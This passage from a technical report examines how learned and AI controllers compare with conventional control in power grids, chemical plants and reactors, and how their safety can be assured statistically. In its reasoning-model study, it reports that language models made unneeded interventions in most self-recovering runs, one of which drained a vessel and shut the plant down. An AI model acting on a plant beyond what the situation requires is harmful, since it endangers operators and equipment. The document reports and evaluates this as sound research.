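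ERCOT retrains these models every day on the previous 240 hours of data. This limits drift as conditions change, but after ten mild days the training data contains no severe freeze. ERCOT runs an additional deep-learning model for some extreme weather. To learn how such a forecast performs on the worst days, an owner would have to score those days separately over several years.

PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia, abandoned a learned forecast that had tested well. The model predicted net interchange, the power flowing between PJM and its neighbours. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) reports that it performed exceptionally well on some of the connections and that the team planned to put it into production. But the team consisted of volunteers with other jobs,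 and PJM had nobody to evaluate and maintain the model, so it produced no practical gain.

Learned forecasting models needed maintenance. Walter and colleagues note that weekday peak load in PJM's area fell by an average of 10.4% between March and May 2020, when pandemic restrictions changed how people used electricity. Models trained on earlier years had learned relationships that no longer held. Coding agents have probably made upkeep easier since 2024, but someone still has to notice that a forecast has gone wrong and decide when to stop using it.

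PJM's other projects stopped for different reasons. One model read outage tickets to predict when new transmission equipment would go live, a job that staff did slowly and with errors. It balanced false alarms and misses reasonably well, but each company's tickets needed different preparation, and PJM left the decision to people. Another project detected unusual load patterns as a storm crossed the region. The anomalies were visible on the map but did not show dispatchers what to do, which limited the value of detecting them.

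A learned tool for finding errors in ERCOT's market prices may offer a larger gain, because the conventional method is weak and a false alarm just takes up some of an analyst's time. Staff now use a rule-based method that is slow and misses errors, and some problems could stay hidden for more than six months. ERCOT is developing a replacement that combines statistical tests with learned models, and early results suggest faster diagnosis.

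### Advice and dispatch in grid control rooms

When a power line is about to overload, a grid operator can pay some generators to produce less and others to produce more. The operator can also change how lines connect inside a substation, which redirects the flow at almost no cost. Finding a good arrangement is hard because the number of combinations doubles with each two-position switch, reaching about a trillion with 40 switches. Engineers have studied the idea since the 1980s, but operators still rarely use it.

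*GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes a tool that recommends such changes to operators at TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator. Leyli-abadi and colleagues call it the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission control room. The tool offers several plans so that operators do not simply accept or dismiss a single recommendation. Finding out how operators actually use such advice takes experiments on human supervision.

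GridOptions is weak evidence for learned systems, however well it works. Its core is an optimisation method that searches for several good, distinct plans, using objectives that engineers wrote explicitly. By the definitions used here, it is closer to conventional software than to a controller that learned its behaviour from data.

Researchers have trained reinforcement-learning controllers for the same job, but according to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025), these controllers often learn to do nothing, because the default arrangement is usually satisfactory and better ones are rare. Suppose the default is adequate in 97% of hours. A controller that never acts is then right 97% of the time but doesn't help in the remaining hours, when the operator needs it. A fair test would score the congested hours separately and compare the learned controller with a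 conventional search given the same amount of time.

NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, reviewed tools for optimising network layout. It found promising trials, but the tools remained in test environments or gave limited support in control rooms. Only a handful of transmission operators had begun to implement machine learning for this.

Swissgrid (2026), Switzerland's national transmission operator, describes a pilot tool that predicts how much control energy the grid will soon need, picks the cheapest offers and activates them without waiting for approval. Control energy is power that the operator buys at short notice to correct an imbalance between supply and demand. Staff regularly check the results. Swissgrid calls this an AI tool, a label that covers optimisation as well as learning. Conventional software can sort offers by price without error, so learning could add value mainly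 through the prediction. Swissgrid could measure that value by running the same sorting program with a conventional forecast and comparing the costs over the same imbalances.

### Set-point optimisation

The best-known savings have come from data-centre cooling. In 2016, Google and its DeepMind laboratory reported that machine-learning recommendations had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. Two years later, Google let a learned system adjust the cooling equipment directly, within limits, and reported average savings of around 30%. Those savings are relative to the plants' performance before AI control, so a good conventional optimiser might have achieved some of them.

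In later trials with the equipment company Trane, engineers from DeepMind and Google tested a reinforcement-learning controller on the cooling systems of two commercial sites. They reported smaller savings, of about 9% and 13%, in a 2022 paper. The buildings differed from Google's data centres, so the lower figures do not prove that the earlier ones were inflated. The newer figures are probably a better guide for an ordinary owner, whose plant has fewer sensors and already runs on a vendor's standard rules.

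Cooling suits a learned optimiser because chillers, pumps and towers interact in ways that are tedious to model by hand, the best combination keeps changing with the weather, and a slightly wrong set-point wastes some electricity without endangering anyone.

Refineries and large chemical units are a harder market for learned systems, because many already have model predictive control. A learned optimiser has the best chance where the process is strongly nonlinear or the predictive controller's model is outdated. In the second case, the owner should compare the price of the learned system with the price of updating the old model. Most published results from refineries come from vendors and their customers, who have little reason to publicise a unit that gained nothing.

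### Direct control

Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, has one of the longest field records for a learned controller that moves valves directly. In early 2022, its reinforcement-learning software ran a distillation column for 35 days without a break at a Japanese chemical plant now owned by ENEOS Materials. The controller had to keep the product within specification and liquid levels steady while using as much waste heat as possible, even when rain or snow changed the column's temperature. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the system in 2023 after about a year of use.

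Yokogawa reported that the controller used 40% less steam than manual control. Operators had been adjusting the valves themselves because, according to the company, neither PID nor existing advanced control could handle this part of the column. In the terms of the earlier test, the 40% compares the learned controller (L) with human operators (H), because conventional control (C) was reportedly unavailable. The company's claim is plausible, since the plant would probably have automated the valves if a simple loop had worked. But the figure comes from the vendor, and a newly designed predictive controller might have achieved part of the saving.

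In 2025 Yokogawa reported a second, larger application at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several learned controllers run a unit that removes acid gases. The company put the savings at 10–15% for both steam and amine, the liquid that absorbs the gases, and about 5% for electricity. These figures also come from the vendor, but the application does show that the method has moved beyond a single column.

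In nuclear power, learned systems have to be compared with a much better conventional baseline. Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis (2026), in *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning*, trained neural networks to imitate a nonlinear model predictive controller for a pressurised-water reactor. The controller adds or dilutes boron in the cooling water as the reactor follows changing grid demand, and it must keep the balance of power between the top and bottom of the core within a strict limit.

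The training data came from 260 simulated runs of 48 hours each, and the researchers added 100 more for each network they tested. In 1,000 new simulated runs, the learned controllers acting alone broke the limit in 2–8% of runs, while the predictive controller never did. They also held the power balance less closely to its target, with an average penalty for deviations 7–15% higher. Because they were trained to imitate the predictive controller, which is designed to minimise that penalty, they could hardly do better on it, so the only possible gain was in computing time.

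Closer imitation did not always make control safer. The network that copied the predictive controller most closely stayed within the limit in 95.3% of runs, while a slightly less accurate one did so in 97.8%. Choosing between them by average accuracy would have meant using the one that failed about twice as often.

Beja-Battais and colleagues got better results when they used the networks only to supply a first guess for each decision, which the predictive controller then improved in repeated steps. Three of the four versions stayed within the limit in every run, and the fourth did so in 99.6% of runs. Computing time for a 48-hour run fell by about a sixth, from 348 seconds to between 286 and 294.

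A plant probably does not need that saving in computing time, because the conventional controller already required only about six minutes of computing for two days of reactor operation. The saving would matter more on slower hardware, or when a grid operator changes its request at the last minute and the controller's usual first guess is poor. All the results come from a simulator of one plant, and the tests varied demand and reactor conditions but not the plant itself.

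### Emergency grid control

After a major fault, a grid operator may have to disconnect some customers within seconds to prevent the voltage from collapsing. Today's automatic schemes mostly carry out actions that engineers chose at least a day earlier for the worst case they could foresee, so on most days they disconnect more customers than necessary.

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, began training reinforcement-learning controllers for this problem in 2019. Early simulations suggested that the controllers could reduce the number of affected customers by 20–65% and shorten recovery by 16% (PNNL, 2019). PNNL then worked with Google, the software company V&R Energy and the utility PacifiCorp until late 2022. The team trained its controllers on a synthetic Texas grid with 2,000 nodes, then moved on to a model of a real grid with about 20,000.

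PNNL's *High Performance Adaptive Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-based Real-time Emergency Control (HADREC)* (2023) gives the final results. On PacifiCorp's models and real data, the response was about 20% faster than with an existing industrial application, and the result for tripped generator output was 70% better. The team also built a hybrid that switches between learned and rule-based control, and connected its software to V&R Energy's commercial tools. The controller never operated a live grid. PNNL released the code and listed no follow-on funding.

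Huang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Intelligent Emergency Control for Large-scale Power Systems*, tested a learned controller in 56,000 scenarios on a synthetic Texas grid with more than 3,000 nodes. It disconnected 26% less load on average than the existing rule-based control and did better in 99.7% of the scenarios. The remaining scenarios, about 168, are the most important for an emergency function. The average gain would outweigh disconnecting slightly too much load in those cases, but blackouts would rule the controller out.

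The relevant comparison for a learned system is with the best conventional method that can finish in time. A fixed scheme designed for the worst case has to be wasteful on ordinary days, so almost any method that uses current conditions should beat it. Conventional optimisation can also use current conditions, though it may be too slow for a large grid in an emergency. More recent research, including work on a shielded grid controller published in April 2026, has turned to safeguards, but this line of work includes no evidence from real emergencies.

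### Reasoning models in abnormal situations

Conventional control handles the conditions its designers planned for. When a plant leaves those conditions, because a feed changes composition or a supply fails, an operator has to work out what is wrong and correct it before the safety system shuts the plant down. In *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (August 2026), Alhazmi, who works at the chemical company SABIC, tested whether general-purpose language models could do this job without special training.

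The test plant was the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant with a reactor, a separator and several other units. Its complete conventional control system has ordinary regulating loops, a component that corrects the mix of reactants, and another that cuts production when a limit comes close. Alhazmi's baseline kept only the regulating loops.

Software called the language model when an alarm sounded, and otherwise every two hours. The software supplied the distance to each limit, recent trends and a forecast of what would happen if nobody acted. The model could try an action in a simulator before choosing. It then named a probable cause and selected one action from a fixed menu: change a set-point within limits, switch on an extra component, run a prepared procedure such as a 25% production cut, do nothing, or shut down. The model could not move valves directly.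 A separate program checked its choice, and the action took effect after a simulated delay of three minutes.

Each of the 13 scenarios was run three times with different measurement noise. In five scenarios the plant would recover without help, in five the baseline always ended in a shutdown, and in three the plant had to switch to a different product grade that the baseline could not reach. A run succeeded if the plant was still operating within all its hard limits after 48 hours.

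| Control above the regulating loops | Successful runs out of 39 | Model cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 24 | – |
| Both extra conventional components | 39 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high reasoning effort | 39 | $2.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | $0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low reasoning effort | 38 | $1.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 | $0.67 |

The best models rescued 15 of 39 runs when compared with the baseline, but none when compared with the complete conventional system, which had already succeeded in every run. Alhazmi openly acknowledges this baseline problem. The models succeeded largely by switching on the components that the baseline lacked. A fixed table of rules, such as cutting production when the pressure becomes critical, also kept the plant running in all 15 safety-critical runs.

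The models also produced less when they succeeded. In those 15 runs, Claude Sonnet 5 at high effort fed the reactor about 19% less raw material than the complete conventional system did. It kept slightly further from the pressure limit, which is a sensible default for a controller new to the plant but expensive when the plant runs all year.

Diagnosis was the models' clearest advantage. Claude Sonnet 5 identified the right cause in all 15 safety-critical runs, compared with 2 for the rule table. The scoring was generous because a run counted as correct if any of the model's successive diagnoses was right. The model's final answers were less accurate. A correct diagnosis still shows a maintenance crew where to look, which no rule about pressure can do. An owner could use the model to advise on causes and leave corrective action to conventional components.

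Across the four configurations, the models intervened unnecessarily in 42 of the 60 runs in which the plant would have recovered by itself. The plant stayed within its limits in 41 of those 42 runs. In the other, GLM-5.2 misclassified a passing disturbance as a compound fault and made a series of changes that each passed the checks but together drained a vessel and shut the plant down.

In the three scenarios that required a new product grade, the results depended heavily on the information the model received. At first, Claude Sonnet 5 did not act on one of the requested changes, because the summary listed the target and the measurement side by side without stating the difference. Once Alhazmi added the difference, the model reached the right grade every time. He tested this change on the same scenarios that had exposed the problem, so the improvement still needs to be confirmed on new ones.

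Alhazmi made no comparison with human operators, who do this job today. The study included no faulty sensors or sticking valves, and engineers had already prepared a useful component or procedure for every situation it tested. The cases it left out are those where a plant most needs judgement and where a reasoning model might outperform a rule table. The sample is also small. For Claude Sonnet 5 at high effort, the 95% confidence interval for the difference from the complete conventional system runs from 9 percentage points worse to 9 better. The study does establish that a cheap, general-purpose model can supervise a simulated plant through a menu of safe actions, which would have been surprising a few years ago.

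### Why protective relays use little machine learning

Utilities have installed very few learned relays, although researchers have published many papers on them. Hu and colleagues could present only two existing applications in their 2023 review for the IEEE's relaying committee. One is the neural network that detects when a secondary arc has gone out. The other uses expert rules and an evolutionary search to help engineers choose relay settings before installation, so it makes no decisions during a fault.

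The shortage of fault examples is the most persistent obstacle. China's State Grid recorded about 2,000 faults in a year on some 620,000 kilometres of high-voltage lines. At that rate, a 100-kilometre line would produce about one example every three years. A relay must handle many combinations of fault type, location, resistance and timing, as well as disturbances it should not react to. Progress in AI since 2023 has not removed this obstacle, because it does not increase the number of faults.

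To get more data, engineers can add records from other lines, but patterns from one part of a grid may not hold in another. They can also simulate as many faults as they like, but real faults often look different from simulated ones. Hu and colleagues describe a project on relay errors in which researchers trained a classifier on 3,495 simulated disturbances of seven types, but the 81 real events available for testing covered only two of those types.

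Conventional relays are also extremely good already. Hu and colleagues calculate that a learned scheme with a 99.9% success rate would still cause dozens of failures a day if utilities used it across a major grid. At one error per thousand decisions, for example, 30,000 decisions a day would produce 30 errors. A scheme that scores 99.9% on a test set may therefore be much worse than the relay it is supposed to replace.

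When a conventional relay fails, engineers can usually trace the failure to a setting or an assumption and correct it. A learned relay tends to perform badly on patterns absent from its training data, and the reason is harder to find. It may also need retraining whenever the grid changes, and during retraining the line would depend on other protection or have none.

Conventional relay settings may become less reliable as grids add solar farms, wind farms and batteries. These connect through power electronics, which supply fault currents unlike those of the spinning generators the settings were designed for. Specific problems like this are good candidates for machine learning if field data exist. Hu and colleagues recommend first running a new scheme in monitoring mode, where it cannot trip anything, so that utilities can compare its decisions with those of the existing relay.

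### Where there is still something to gain

The largest credible gains come from jobs that conventional control was doing badly or not at all. At ENEOS Materials, people were turning valves by hand. Cooling plants were using fixed rules to choose set-points for equipment whose best combination changes with the weather. Forecasting has similar potential, because new data about weather or customers can provide information that no feedback loop would have had. An owner choosing a first project could start by listing the set-points that operators still choose by habit.

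Learned systems have much less room to improve on conventional control in well-tuned regulating loops, relays on ordinary lines, and units with a well-maintained predictive controller. A learned system may still save computing time there or help with diagnosis. If it takes over the function itself, it can add new kinds of failure while improving performance by only a percentage point or two.

All the evidence for learned control of a reactor core, learned emergency load shedding and the use of reasoning models to handle abnormal situations comes from simulation. The field results share a weakness, since the figures come from the companies that built, sold or operated the systems. An owner can partly make up for the lack of independent trials by tuning the existing controller before comparing it with the learned one, choosing at random which of the two runs each day, and agreeing with the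 vendor beforehand on how to count a day that goes wrong.

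## How safe a learned function must be, and what it costs to show it

A controller's bad day costs more than steam or electricity if it can end in an explosion or a toxic release. How rarely a learned controller must fail depends on what else stands between its failure and the accident. Most hazardous plants have a separate safety function, such as a trip that shuts the fuel valve when the pressure gets too high. If the process makes D demands a year on the trip, and the trip fails with probability P each time, the number of accidents a year is

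F = D × P.

Suppose, for illustration, that the pressure reaches the trip point once in ten years on average (D = 0.1) and the trip fails on one demand in 200 (P = 0.005). The plant can expect 0.0005 accidents a year, or one in 2,000 years. The owner installs a learned controller that saves fuel by running closer to the pressure limit, and the pressure now reaches the trip point once every two years (D = 0.5). Accidents rise to 0.0025 a year, or one in 400 years, even though the trip hasn't changed. To restore the original accident rate, the owner needs a trip that fails one-fifth as often, on one demand in 1,000.

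The multiplication is valid only if demands are rare and whatever upsets the controller does not also disable the trip. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, grades a safety function by its probability of failure on demand if demands come no more than once a year, and by dangerous failures per hour if they come more often. Both scales have the same four safety integrity levels (SILs).

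| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The old trip is at SIL 2. A trip that fails on exactly one demand in 1,000 is on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3, so the owner would need SIL 3 equipment to have any margin. That often means duplicate sensors and valves, and a vendor's estimate of the fuel saving is unlikely to include their cost.

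An owner can also start from the accident limit and calculate how many demands the learned controller may cause. If the plant may have at most F accidents a year, all causes together may produce at most F/P demands a year, which is 0.1 with the original figures. If pump failures and operating errors already produce 0.06 a year, the learned controller may add 0.04, or one demand every 25 years.

IEC 61511, the corresponding standard for process plants, limits the risk reduction an owner can claim for ordinary control equipment, however well it performs. The safety-engineering firm Kenexis explains in its podcast that such equipment may count for a risk reduction of at most 10 when it serves as a layer of protection, and that the analysis of one accident scenario may include it at most twice. The owner must also assume a minimum rate at which failures of the control system itself could start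 an accident. *Process control systems*, a post on an instrumentation forum, gives this minimum as 10⁻⁵ failures an hour, or about one in 11 years. The learned controller above needs to fail no more than once in 25 years. The owner cannot claim that rate unless the controller is built to the safety standard, and otherwise has to improve the trip.

If a learned system performs the safety function itself, its errors count directly towards P, as do those of every other component in the chain. Suppose P must not exceed 0.005, and the sensors account for 0.001 and the shut-off valve for 0.002. That leaves 0.002 for a learned classifier that decides when to trip, so it may miss at most one real emergency in 500.

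*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) uses a system's fault tree, a diagram of the failures that can combine into an accident, to derive an allowance of this kind for the model inside. Its example is a detector that confirms a sign only after detecting it in at least x of n looks, so n − x + 1 misses make it fail. If it needs three detections in five looks and misses the sign in 5% of looks, it fails with a probability of about 0.0012 when the misses are independent. But if whatever hides the sign once usually hides it the next time too, the probability can approach 0.05, which is almost no better than taking a single look.

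### What a clean test record proves

The best result a test can produce is no failures at all. A function that fails with probability p on each demand gets through n independent demands without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the true probability is below p, an engineer needs enough demands that a function right at the limit would pass no more than 5% of the time:

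(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

For p = 0.01, the formula requires 299 demands without a failure. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) applies the same formula to object detectors and shows that no valid test can use fewer demands than it gives without assuming something more about the failures.

For a function that runs continuously with failure rate r, the equivalent is −ln 0.05 / r, or about 3/r, hours without a failure. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 uses this formula to decide how far a test vehicle must drive. Showing a rate below one failure per million hours takes about 3 million hours without a failure, or about 340 years.

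| To show at least | Faultless demands | Or failure-free running |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 29 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 299 | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 2,995 | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 29,956 | 34,000 years |

A function that only just meets its target will almost certainly fail such a test. One twice as good as the SIL 2 limit, failing on one demand in 200, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 demands without a failure. Even one ten times as good as the limit fails the test about a quarter of the time.

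After a failure, the engineer cannot just keep testing until the system passes. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* points out that extending a test after seeing the result raises the chance of accepting a bad system above the intended 5%. The plan can allow for one failure in advance, but the test then needs 473 demands instead of 299.

Demands are also easy to overcount. A thousand readings from one simulated pressure surge count as one demand, because they succeed or fail more or less together. If the owner wants the same assurance for start-up, full load and shutdown separately, each condition needs its own 299 demands.

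No plant can get these numbers from experience. At one demand in ten years, 299 demands take about 3,000 years. Checking the controller is hardly easier, because showing that it causes fewer than 0.1 demands a year takes 30 years without a demand. A controller that causes 0.5 demands a year has a 37% chance of causing none in its first two years, so an owner learns little about the accident risk from two years without a demand. Counting how often the pressure comes close to the trip point would give an earlier warning.

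### The case against testing for very high reliability

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an assessor with no earlier opinion of a program could conclude from perfect running. If it has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After a system runs for 1,000 hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next 1,000. To have even odds that it will run for a billion hours without failing, an assessor must first observe a billion hours without a failure. An assessor who needs a million hours but can test for only 1,000 must practically have believed before the test that the system could run for a million.

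Finding and fixing faults does not solve this problem. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini examined from a command-and-control system, the mean time to failure rose from 289 to 1,054 between the 40th and the 130th failure. Total testing time rose much faster, from 22 times the mean time to failure to 70 times. Testers find and fix the frequent faults early, which leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one.

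In the same year, Butler and Finelli at NASA reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered flight software whose probability of failure in ten hours must not exceed 10⁻⁹. Waiting for a single failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They also extrapolated from one program's fault record, generously assuming that its trend would continue. The program would have needed 23 fixes to reach the required reliability, and the last fault would have taken about 340,000 years to appear.

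Most of a plant's safety functions act so rarely that they can be tested in less time than flight software. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a month could reach the same 10⁻⁹ target in 16 days of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. They gave this result little weight because slow systems usually need more time per test and someone has to decide whether each answer was right. But few plants need a target close to 10⁻⁹. If simulating one emergency takes ten minutes, a single computer can run the 299 demands for SIL 2 in about two days and the 2,995 for SIL 3 in about three weeks.

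In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini returned to their argument and accepted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but they were now more worried about whether the test equipment and the program that checks the results could be trusted. Suppose engineers think there is a 5% chance that their simulator omits a kind of emergency that makes up 2% of the real ones and that the learned function always misses. That doubt alone adds 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001 to the expected probability of failure, which is all that SIL 3 allows. More runs on the same simulator cannot reduce it.

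Littlewood and Strigini also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit, often 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand. They argued that the level an assessor can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence and the money available. On these figures, SIL 1 and the lower part of SIL 2 look achievable for a learned function with a good simulator. Beyond that, most of the work would probably go into showing that the simulator is accurate.

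### How retraining and drift weaken the evidence

A test record applies only to one version of a model under one set of conditions. When a programmer corrects a line in a conventional controller, a reviewer can often see which behaviour the change could affect. Retraining can change every parameter of a network, so a reviewer can't identify any part that still behaves as it did in the test. ERCOT can retrain its forecasting models every day because it can check each new version against the next day's electricity use. If a learned trip were retrained every day, no single version would face 299 demands outside a simulator.

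Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) found in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* that relying on an old system's record to assess its replacement can be too optimistic, even if the replacement is certain to be no worse. In an invented example, an assessor initially considers an old system equally likely to fail on one demand in 10 or one in 10,000. After 100 faultless demands, the assessor can all but rule out the bad case, and the expected probability of failure is about 0.0001. Now suppose the replacement improves the bad case to one in 100 and leaves the good case unchanged. The replacement is better, but a system that fails on one demand in 100 can easily pass 100 tests. After the same clean record, the replacement's expected probability of failure is therefore about 0.0028, or 27 times that of the old system.

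Littlewood and colleagues also calculated what an assessor who isn't completely certain can safely claim. If the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse, the new system's expected probability of failure before any tests is 0.11 on the most cautious reading of those beliefs. It falls to 0.00104 after 1,000 demands without a failure, but only to 0.001 after 10,000.

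The safety evidence for a model can stop being valid even if nobody retrains it, because the plant around it changes. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives an example of how much a test result depends on the mix of cases. A classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on one of 100 cats and 900 dogs. With Germany's actual mix of cats and dogs, it is 90.7%.

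The same thing can happen to a learned relay. Suppose it misses 0.2% of ordinary faults and 5% of faults fed by solar farms. If solar farms feed one fault in 20, the relay misses 0.44% overall, which is within SIL 2. If they feed three faults in ten a few years later, the same relay misses 1.6%, which is only SIL 1. CISA and its partner agencies list changes to a production process as a cause of drift, so an owner should treat a new feedstock or a new type of generator as a reason to retest.

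Some of the old evidence still counts after conditions change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, considered an autonomous vehicle that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. In their numerical example, an assessor was 90% confident that summer was no more dangerous, and 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios could replace only about 120 summer ones. The software stayed the same, so the figure does not cover retraining.

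### Ways to need fewer tests

Assessors usually know something about a system before they test it, such as how carefully the team works or how similar products have performed, and they can use this as prior evidence. How much it helps depends on how much of it they can justify. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, start with an assessor who considers every failure probability equally likely. The software must then handle 4,602 demands without failure to give 99% confidence that it will handle the next 46. If the assessor can justify only a few broad features of that belief and assumes the worst about the rest, the requirement rises to between 39,000 and 47,000 demands.

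A short conventional program may contain no faults, and careful checking can make this quite likely. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, 100,000 faultless tests support a cautious estimate of one failure in about 7,400 demands. If the assessor is also 95% sure that the old system had no faults, the estimate improves to about one in 1.6 million. This argument is hard to make for a neural network. Wiesbrock expects every learned system to keep some shortcomings, which rules out a high prior probability of perfection.

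These calculations normally treat demands as independent. Salako and Zhao (2022) warn in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that ignoring even slight correlations between failures can, in the worst case, produce dangerously optimistic claims. Failures in learned systems are likely to be correlated, since one unfamiliar situation can cause a run of errors.

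An owner can also gather evidence in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this could justify certifying an aircraft after perhaps 1,000 test flights, although the type will eventually make many millions. The tests need only support confidence in the first six months of operation with a small fleet, and experience from those months then supports confidence in the next stage with a larger fleet. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), researchers have since formalised the idea for autonomous vehicles as "confidence bootstrapping". A water company could similarly run a learned pump controller at one station before installing it at others. The method is much less useful for a trip with one demand in ten years, because even ten plants together would supply only one demand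 a year.

Formal verification replaces some of the sampling with proof. Suppose an invented network sets a valve from a pressure of x bar. Its one hidden unit computes h = max(0, 2x − 15), and the valve opening is 50 − 10h per cent. For any pressure between 7.8 and 8.2 bar, h is between 0.6 and 1.4, so the valve is between 36% and 44% open. This calculation covers every pressure in the range, including those nobody will test. Verification software does the same for much larger networks, but it needs more complex methods because simple ranges like these widen from layer to layer.

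Such a proof needs a property that someone can write down, like "Never open the valve beyond 60% when the pressure is above 9 bar." "Recognise every developing voltage collapse" is harder to state because nobody can list all the measurements that a collapse might produce. Littlewood and Strigini raised a related objection to proofs about conventional software in 1993, which was that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and this description may not match the real ones. For a closed-loop controller, the description has to include the plant, so errors in the plant model matter as much as they do in simulation.

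Engineers can combine proof with testing. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) does this for ordinary programs, using symbolic reasoning where it is practical and random sampling for the remaining inputs, and obtains a failure rate with a stated confidence. If engineers could prove that a learned function handles the situations that make up 90% of its demands, it could fail on up to 10% of the remaining, more difficult demands and still meet an overall limit of 0.01. They would then need 29 faultless tests from those remaining demands instead of 299 from the whole range. This works only if the proof really covers 90% of the demands.

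Owners can reduce the burden further by restricting where the learned system may act. A pump controller might run only between 20% and 80% of capacity, and only while all its sensors agree. This leaves fewer conditions to test and makes proofs easier. Wiesbrock adds that engineers must describe how often each condition occurs within the range, and shows how to do this for automated trains, where conditions include weather, tracks, signals and road crossings. A runtime safeguard has to detect when the system leaves the range, and another agent has to take over. Plants tend to leave their normal range during disturbances, so the fallback may have to handle most of the hard cases.

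### What the standards ask for

IEC 61508 mostly prescribes how to develop software, with stricter practices at higher safety integrity levels (SILs). According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it also recommends statistical testing, most strongly at SIL 4, while acknowledging that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini found it astonishing in 2011 that experts still disagreed about what following the practices for a given level implies about a system's reliability. Many of the practices also assume that a reviewer can trace each requirement to a piece of code, but a trained network has no line of code for a requirement such as "trip when the voltage is collapsing".

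ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually known as TR 5469, was written to deal with this. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around equipment that AI controls, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. As a technical report, it offers guidance and sets no binding requirements. It sorts the technology into three classes:

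- In Class I, engineers can develop and review the system with existing safety standards.
- In Class II, existing standards are not enough, but engineers can name the properties the system needs and find methods to check them.
- In Class III, nobody knows a sufficient set of properties and methods.

The class depends on the job as well as the algorithm. The tiny valve network above might fit Class I, because anyone can calculate everything it does. A large network that recognises voltage collapse would be in Class II at best.

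TR 5469 combines the class with a usage level, which describes how closely the technology is connected to safety.

| Usage level | Where the AI is used | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In a safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically | A classifier that trips a turbine |
| A2 | In a safety-related system, without automatic decisions | Diagnosis of a worn shut-off valve |
| B1, B2 | Only during development; the resulting function can (B1) or cannot (B2) decide automatically | Software that proposes trip settings |
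| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A controller that changes the demand rate |
| D | Outside the safety function, and too well separated to affect it | A maintenance forecast on an office computer |

The energy-saving controller that raised demands on the trip from 0.1 to 0.5 a year belongs at level C, because it made accidents five times as frequent. Since the controller has no connection to the trip, an owner may be inclined to put it at level D, where the AI needs no special safety measures. At the other levels, the guidance for Class II is to find suitable methods for each property the system needs. According to the guidance, no adequate set of requirements is known for Class III.

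A successor, TS 22440, is meant to turn this guidance into requirements. ISO/IEC registered the first part, "Requirements", as a project in May 2024. The second part contains guidance, and the third gives examples of application. The third was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026, and committee drafts can change considerably before publication. An owner who wants a vendor to comply with TS 22440 should therefore name the part and exact version in the contract.

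### What assurance costs

The best-documented figures for assurance effort come from conventional software. In 2009, Klein and colleagues published a machine-checked proof that seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C, meets its specification. Designing and writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 11, plus another nine for reusable tools and methods. AI has probably greatly reduced the effort such proofs take since then. A learned controller also needs, among other things, a validated simulator, representative data and monitoring for drift. According to NEI Magazine's summary of a review for the US nuclear regulator, AI in safety systems may need additional testing before a plant starts up.

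Assurance and accident risk can change the business case for a learned controller. In an example with illustrative figures, the controller saves $400,000 a year compared with the best conventional alternative. Assurance costs $1.5 million initially and $150,000 a year to keep up. The controller also raises demands on a trip from 0.1 to 0.5 a year, as in the first example, which adds 0.002 accidents a year at $100 million each.

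| | Ignoring accidents | Counting accidents |
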